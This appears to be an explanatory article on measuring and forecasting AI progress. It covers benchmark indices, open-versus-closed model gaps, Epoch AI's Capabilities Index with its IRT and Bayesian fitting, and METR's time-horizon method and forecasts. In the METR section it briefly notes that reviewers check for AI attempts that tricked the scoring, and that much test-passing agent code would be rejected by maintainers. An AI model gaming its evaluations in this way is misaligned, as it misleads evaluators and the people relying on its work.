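Suppose system A beats system B on two benchmarks and loses to it on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two more systems join the comparison. They trail both A and B on the first two benchmarks but score between them on the third. A drops to fourth place on that benchmark, which raises its average rank to 2. B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither system's test results have changed. B also takes the lead in win rate, where A was ahead by 67% to 33% and B is now ahead by 78% to 67%. A company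 could cause such a switch by releasing two versions of the same system, and removing them would reverse it.

Ranks are also a poor basis for forecasting. The best system is always near first place, so its average rank barely changes however quickly AI improves. Scores measured relative to the current best system have the same drawback. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed systems by setting the best result of each era to 100 on each of four benchmarks and averaging the scores. Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such scores show how far one system trailed another at the time, but the same score can represent very different abilities in different eras.

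Elo ratings can shift in a similar way, because evaluators estimate them from contests among the systems in the pool. When Artificial Analysis adds a system to its index, it therefore freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in that system's score. Systems added later can change an earlier system's rating on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard but not its index score.

### From a gap in points to a gap in months

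An index can also show how far one group of systems trails another. The most common comparison is between closed systems and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* explains the usual method, which is to take the best open system's score and count how many months earlier a closed system first reached it.

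This method works on an ordinal scale because it needs only the order of the scores. The alternative, dividing the gap by the rate of improvement, assumes that the scale has equal intervals. In April 2026 the best open systems were six points behind GPT-5.5 on version 4.0, a gap of about three months at 25 points a year.

Under either method, the index still depends on which benchmarks it includes. Version 4.1 widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and the best of the three open systems in the earlier table from six points to 11. Artificial Analysis reported that version 5.0 widened the open-weight gap from three points to 12. That 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best system already available to download scored about 33, or 25 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

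Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight systems had trailed the best closed ones on the ECI by an average of four months, or eight points. It had earlier estimated three months and about seven points.

The measured lag of open models also seems to depend on whether the tests are public. Using 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* estimated a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Open developers may have tuned their systems more closely to public tests, or the private tests may happen to cover skills in which those systems are weaker. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0. This may partly explain why the open-weight gap widened, though the company changed the subjects of the tests at the same time.

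Different sets of benchmarks give dates months apart for when anyone will be able to download a system as capable as today's best. If the lags hold, Epoch AI's four-month lag implies that the equivalent of October 2026's best closed system will be available to download in February 2027. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks would put the date between June and August 2027.

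## Fitting one capability scale to many benchmarks

A weighted average can compare only systems that took the same tests, so when its builder replaces a benchmark, earlier and later values are no longer comparable. Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) to solve a similar problem, comparing pupils who sat different exams. An index builder can use IRT instead of setting weights. The builder assumes a formula that predicts scores from each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded scores.

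### How overlapping tests link systems

Suppose system A scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, while system B has taken only the hard test and scored 73%. In the Rasch model, the logit of a score equals ability minus difficulty. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, A's ability is 2, because 88% has a logit of 2. A's 27% has a logit of −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. B's 73% has a logit of 1, so B's ability is 4. The model predicts that B would score 98% on the easy test.

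The Rasch model assumes that both tests separate systems equally sharply. If the hard test separates them twice as sharply, each unit of ability is worth two logits on it. Its difficulty is then 2.5 and B's ability is 3, so B's lead over A shrinks from two units to one even though the scores are the same. Determining which assumption is right requires results from several systems that took both tests. Lewis's objection that modelling assumptions produce the intervals on the ECI is therefore strongest where few systems connect one group of benchmarks to another.

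IRT normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Many AI benchmarks publish only an overall score, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit back into a percentage. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which is the benchmark's discrimination, is steep when the tasks are about equally hard.

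Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on the ECI, 145.4, but different slopes. The last column below converts its figures into time, assuming a pace of 14 ECI points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
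| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 | 2.5 years |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 | 11 months |

AI might seem to be improving more than twice as fast to a forecaster who saw only the ARC-AGI scores as to one who saw only the WeirdML scores. On the fitted scale, both sets of scores are consistent with the same progress.

### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues used Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, which combines Epoch's own results with scores from outside sources. They dropped any system with three or fewer scores. That left 179 systems, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 there would be if every system had a score on every benchmark. From these scores they estimated a capability for each system and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

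The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It uses these values to predict every score, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty for extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in fitted capability over time comes from the scores.

The fitted values explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, and to predict time horizons.

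### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding five to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also doesn't change the predictions. To set the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a language benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

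The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This 20-point gap corresponds to 0.84 units in the paper, so one unit is roughly 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because the ECI uses newer data.

Because the scores of two systems are fixed, new data can change the forecast for a target written as an ECI number even when the systems themselves haven't changed. Suppose new data made the underlying gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 look 10% larger. Epoch AI would still call that gap 20 points, so every other gap would shrink by about 9%. A system at 174 would drop to about 172, and a rate of 14 points a year would become 12.7. The wait for a fixed target of 190 would grow from 14 months to 17. A target defined as a score on a particular benchmark would avoid this problem, because the benchmark's difficulty would move with the rest of the scale.

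Refitting the scale can also change the ranking of systems. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in an Epoch AI table with results up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by a quarter of a point in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a system's score can shift slightly even when its own results stay the same, because each fit uses all the data together.

### Weights that nobody chose

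Nobody assigns weights to the benchmarks in the ECI, but some affect a system's score far more than others. A result near 50% gives a precise estimate of a system's capability, because a small change in capability would have changed the result noticeably, while a result near 100% shows little more than that the system is well above the benchmark's difficulty. In a least-squares fit, a score of 50% has about 28 times as much influence on a system's estimated capability as a score of 95% on a benchmark with the same slope. Benchmarks with steeper slopes also have more influence near their midpoints, where one with ARC-AGI's slope has about seven times the influence of one with WeirdML's.

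The estimate for one of the best systems therefore depends mostly on the hardest benchmarks and hardly at all on the saturated ones. The reverse is true for a weak system. This is useful for tracking progress over many years, but it means that the estimates for early and late systems are based on different kinds of task.

A benchmark's weight also depends on how its publisher groups the questions. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but supplies one score per system, the same as a much smaller benchmark. If a publisher split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a system's results on one benchmark point to an ECI of 150, its results on another point to 160, and the two have equal influence. The estimate is 155. Splitting the second benchmark in two raises the estimate to 156.7, an increase equal to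 about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists several pairs of related benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and two parts of FrontierMath. The benchmarks in a pair can differ in difficulty, but each pair still contributes two scores for one type of task. When a system has been tested on both the old and new versions of the same part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI keeps only the score from the new version.

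New benchmarks cause a different problem, because most systems at first score close to zero, on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, and the slope is also hard to estimate. If the best system scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is about 19 points above that system's capability with ARC-AGI's slope, and 49 points above it with WeirdML's. If capability grows by 14 points a year, a score of 50% is projected to be 16 months away in the first case and three and a half years away in the second. Forecasters should therefore be wary of any target set by a benchmark on which no system has yet done well.

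### What is in the basket

The ECI began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The list has since grown to 59, and Epoch AI reports scores for 264 systems. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older benchmarks.

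Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and faulty questions before fitting the scale. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers becomes 70%. Without this correction, points that no system could earn on a faulty benchmark would be counted as a lack of ability.

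METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks, though it was not among the original 38. One benchmark out of 59 probably has a limited effect on the scale, but the scale and the time horizon are no longer fully independent evidence when they agree.

Ho and colleagues think their collection was probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. To test how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, they dropped some at random and refitted the model 100 times. The estimated rate of progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year in 95% of the runs, so a 20-point gap would take between 1.3 and 2 years to close. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark. But the test can't be used to estimate the trend for a different mix of work, because random subsets of a collection heavy in mathematics will usually be heavy in mathematics too.

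To check whether developers had tuned their systems to well-known tests, they also compared recent benchmarks on which a leading company had published a result with recent benchmarks on which none had. Systems scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised group, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar differences, so the result was not statistically significant. With about ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

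### The move to a Bayesian model

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model that uses the same formula for expected scores. The new model starts with a wide range of possible capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and gives more probability to combinations that make the recorded scores more likely, instead of finding a single best set of values. Epoch AI now publishes the mean of each system's capability distribution as that system's ECI, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

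In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between systems. The original paper measured uncertainty by moving one system's capability until the total error rose by 5%, a threshold that does not correspond to any particular probability. Epoch AI later estimated uncertainty by refitting the index on 500 resampled datasets. The Bayesian program produces thousands of plausible versions of the whole scale, so an analyst can count in how many of them one system scores higher than another.

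Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so neither has an interval under either method. Every other system's interval describes its position relative to those two, and tends to be wider for systems far from them. In September 2026, before the change, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans five and a half months of progress.

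The Bayesian model gives near-perfect scores more weight than least squares does, because it assumes that results vary less as they approach 0% or 100%. At a typical level of noise, a score of 50% has about four times the influence of a score of 95%, compared with 28 times under least squares.

The statistical distribution behind the new model also cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%, a step called clipping. The blogger Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of clipping values affects the results. For example, suppose a system gets a perfect score on a benchmark with typical noise, and an analyst uses the published formula to compare expected scores of 97% and 90%. Clipping the perfect score to 99.9% instead of 99% makes the evidence for 97% over 90% almost 50 times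 stronger. The same choice would have made almost no difference under least squares.

A system's other scores weaken this effect, and Epoch AI includes only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Strong systems with many perfect scores on older tests are the most exposed to it, and forecasts start from these systems.

### A second dimension in the scores

The ECI gives each system one number, so it cannot represent a system that is better than its rivals at coding but worse at mathematics. Such differences show up as errors in the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its fitted capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests systems on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

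Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. He used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between systems. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability in their model. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

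Epoch AI has since built versions of the index for single fields. Its work with Barry, who announced it in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, found that Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than other language models. The software version is the better starting point for a forecast about software work. The choice of version reverses the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but the gap between them on either version is less than three months of progress.

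A second dimension matters more when test-takers have very different strengths. People find some visual puzzles easy that AI systems find hard, and the reverse is true of specialist science questions. No single number can reproduce both patterns, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills when it adds human test-takers.

### How fast the index is rising

To measure how fast frontier capability was rising, Ho and colleagues fitted a line through the systems that had the highest capability when they came out. Using data from 2023 onwards, they estimated that it rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they added the sparse data on older systems, the estimate fell to 0.42 units a year.

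A single straight line may not describe the trend well. The best fit with one change in slope puts that change in April 2024, when the rate nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. With the older systems included, the change comes in mid-2024 and the increase is smaller, at about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

Epoch AI later measured progress at the frontier separately for reasoning models and other models. In data from September 2026, reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024, and other models had improved by six points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The table shows how long a 20-point gain, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take at each of these rates.

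| Trend | Rate | Time for 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, before April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 2.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, including systems from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year | 2.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 onwards | 0.55 units a year | 1.5 years |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 points a year | 1.4 years |
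| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 0.69 units a year | 1.2 years |

GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is shorter than any of the times in the table. The frontier rose faster than either of Epoch AI's two trend lines in that period because it jumped from one to the other. When reasoning models arrived, their line was already nearly five points above that of the other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. A forecast that uses only the new rate doesn't account for the possibility of another jump or a slowdown.

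For a target a year or two away, 14 points a year is the most reasonable of these rates. It comes from 13 record-setting systems over 21 months, and all leading systems are now of that type. The six-point rate describes a type of system that no longer sets records. It is still useful as a warning, because a forecaster in early 2024 had no other recent rate to use.

### A forecast from September 2024

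Ho and colleagues tested their method on the period when reasoning models arrived. They fitted a trend using only systems released before September 2024, then compared its projection with actual progress over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because every system that later set a record in their data was a reasoning model. The projection slightly underestimated progress, and it fell further short when they included systems from before 2023.

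The result of such a test depends heavily on where the frontier begins. In the September 2026 ECI data, five systems set records between March 2023 (GPT-4) and June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 2.3 points a year. It predicts a score of 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and does not reach 150 until 2033.

The forecast improves if the trend includes LLaMA-65B, which Meta released 18 days before GPT-4 and which has the highest score in the data up to that point. The line then rises by 9.3 points a year and reaches 150 in August 2026, only a year late. But LLaMA-65B was never at the frontier. It appears to lead because Epoch AI leaves out systems from before 2023, and the older GPT-3.5 scored nearly ten points higher in the earlier table. Epoch AI starts its own trend at GPT-4 for this reason. Here the less defensible choice of data happens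 to give the better forecast, so a successful test on one past date is weak evidence that a method works.

These lines also use scores that Epoch AI calculated with data from after 2024. Someone forecasting at the time would have had fewer results and less certain scores.

### Detecting a change of pace

An index that updates every few weeks might reveal an acceleration soon after it begins. To test how soon, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of AI progress with a known pace. In a typical simulation, capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. They gave each simulated system scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, added noise and fitted the index as usual. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

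With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if all systems sped up together. Noise affected the delay most, and raising it from half to four times the realistic level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every system accelerated than when only a quarter did, but larger accelerations were not much easier to detect.

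When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated histories with no acceleration, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. The simulations also assume that progress speeds up suddenly at a single date, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

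In the historical data, the 1.95-fold increase in April 2024 fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used. About a year of further data has since strengthened the case for that acceleration. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Barry, who has managed the ECI since May 2026, calls the evidence "pretty conclusive". The later data make it very hard to argue that the old trend continued, but they cannot rule out the shared distortion that Lewis describes.

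Claude Fable 5.2 may mark another change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that the model had set a record of 174. On that date, Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to systems released up to June, stood at 168, and the 90% range for a new record-setting system was roughly 164 to 174. The new score is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. Some of the gap may come from the refits and the new statistical method, since Epoch AI fitted the trend to September's scores.

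A forecaster who assumes the rate is still 14 points a year must choose a starting level. The forecast date for reaching 190 is early January 2028 when starting from Fable 5.2's score and early June 2028 when starting from the trend line.

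## Measuring AI by how long tasks take humans

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI systems' scores. For its time horizons, METR instead measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly software tasks, take from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. A typical task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

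Skilled professionals worked for 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Failed attempts don't count, although people failed in 272 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times (originally about eight, now six), using software that gives it access to tools. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, with the pass mark set at human performance. For the research problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers now look for attempts in which the system tricked the scoring.

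METR fits a curve to each system's passes and fails:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average β of about 0.6 on the original suite, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. With the average β, it would succeed on 65% of 55-minute tasks and 35% of 220-minute tasks.

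The curve has the same shape as in IRT, but METR sets each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. METR therefore has to assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute.

Some tasks are very similar, and a large family of similar tasks could dominate the fit. To limit this, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then has a total weight of four, a compromise between counting it as 16 separate tasks and counting it as one.

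The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. From GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in April 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every system's horizon together. By extending the trend, they estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

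### How new tasks and shorter trends move the date

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31. The leading system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, compared with 289 on the old one. The upper end of its 95% interval fell from 21 hours to 12.

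The new suite also steepened the trend, because it lowered the estimates for old systems and raised those for recent ones. The first GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Over the 32 months between that GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one.

The table combines METR's doubling times with Opus 4.5's horizon on each suite. Each date shows when a system would reach a horizon of 167 hours if the horizon kept doubling at the given rate from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025.

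| Systems in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Date for 167 hours | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | August 2028 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | March 2028 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | June 2027 | 89 days | February 2027 |

METR did not retest the systems from before 2023, so the 2019 trend for Time Horizon 1.1 uses their old time horizons. For systems from 2023 onwards, switching to the new task suite brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 moves the date much more, by almost 15 months on the original suite and nearly 18 on the new one.

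The effect was even larger in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method. Fitting the trend only to systems from 2024 and 2025 brought the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years. More doublings remained then, so a change in the doubling rate moved the date more. Dropping the older systems can also raise the current end of the trend line, since the newest systems tend to sit above the long-run trend. The table leaves out this second effect because every date in it is calculated from Opus 4.5's own horizon.

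According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing a mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% reduction equals only just over a month of progress.

### The November 2026 suite

By mid-2026 even the longer tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the leading systems. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Timing people on harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take specialists at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

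In November, Kinniment and colleagues obtained the 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time using new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. That doubling time is about 110 days, between the rates Time Horizon 1.1 gave for systems from 2023 and from 2024. The seven-month rate now looks too slow for a near-term forecast. The 27-hour horizon is harder to judge because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

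Joining the top results from the two suites would give a misleading growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best system in November had a horizon of 27 hours. That is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or a doubling time of nearly eight months. At the fitted doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours would have grown to about 68. The new tasks may be harder than older tasks that take humans equally long, or the very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high. Starting a forecast from 68 hours instead of 27 would bring the date for month-long tasks forward by nearly five months.

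The November report also includes an index called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in one appendix and their checks on the time horizons in another. The 27-hour and 3.6-month figures are time-horizon results, so a forecast based on MCI would need a level, rate and target from that index.

### Asking for 80% success

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also publishes the length of task at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The formula gives a similar ratio, since an 80% chance has a logit of 1.39, and dividing that by a β of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five.

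The two horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. At its release, GPT-5 raised both records by about 25%, to 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures listed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

A stricter standard therefore delays a forecast by a nearly fixed amount of time. If the factor of five still holds, a system with a 27-hour horizon can do tasks of about five and a half hours with 80% reliability. Systems would be able to do month-long tasks at that reliability around May 2028 instead of September 2027, a delay of more than eight months. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the delay would be about 16 months.

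METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success. Extending the formula that far would give a horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or eight minutes for a system whose 50% horizon is 27 hours, but little evidence supports using the formula there. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would distort the result. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could reach 99% success at any task length.

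### What a time horizon does not mean

Despite its name, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work without help. METR finds that when systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A system with a two-hour horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a system the same kind of task every day may therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never.

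The people METR times are new to the project they work on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio applied generally, a month (167 hours) of a maintainer's work would correspond to a horizon of between 835 and about 3,000 hours. At the faster doubling time, reaching that horizon would take eight to 15 months longer than reaching one of 167 hours.

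The measured rate of progress can also depend on whose time is used. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software fixes, with times based on how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of around 70 days on it, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on their own suite. They suspect that the benchmark's times are too short for its easier tasks. This would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks, so systems would appear to improve faster as they progressed from one to the other.

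Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the system works. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This supports extending the trend to somewhat messier work, starting from a lower level of performance, but does not establish that the pace would hold for whole jobs.

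Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. If they rejected half of the passing code at every task length, acceptance could not exceed 50%, and a 50% horizon based on their decisions would not exist. METR adds that the agents might do better with more tuning or human feedback.

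### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to see whether software tasks were unusual. Many of the benchmarks had only overall scores available, so METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. On METR's own task suite, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the full method.

Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and coding ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. At four months per doubling, they would take about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, so forecasts for AI that can do office work through ordinary software should be later than forecasts for AI that only needs to code.

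Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with ten months on a set of mock mathematics contests, where the doubling time was about three months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that the results for individual benchmarks were noisy. Benchmarks also tend to cover work that is easy to score and therefore easy to train on. They provide little evidence about management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

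The method fails when longer tasks are not much harder for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this small decline suggests that its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, a figure that reflects the length of the videos more than the system's ability. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most systems, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Price can be just as poor a guide to difficulty. On a benchmark of paid freelance coding jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

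### Work that needs judgement

Companies can train AI systems by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR examined failed runs and found that AI systems had become much better at recovering from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 for o1. But systems still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had given them. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public system had solved in METR's tests, but on an open-ended research task it chose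 poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought it unlikely that the system could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

By September, METR was testing such work more directly. It gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an open-ended research project with a written report, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026).

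In the November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, AI systems usually matched or beat the skilled people tested, but they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The systems also had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

There has been some progress on designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", a year after rating every system "clearly below the bar". But a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades, and METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly systems will improve. The September 2027 date for month-long tasks therefore applies only to work with checkable answers.

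## Re-analyses of the time-horizon data

METR publishes the human times for its tasks and the results of its test runs, so other researchers can recalculate the horizons under different assumptions. Most of their changes move a leading system's horizon by less than a factor of two, which is less than 3.6 months of progress at the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

### Failures on easy tasks

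In a March note (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry tested how much the results depend on the success curve fitted to each system. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. It solved so many of the suite's tasks that few results constrained its curve for the longest tasks.

In one test, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

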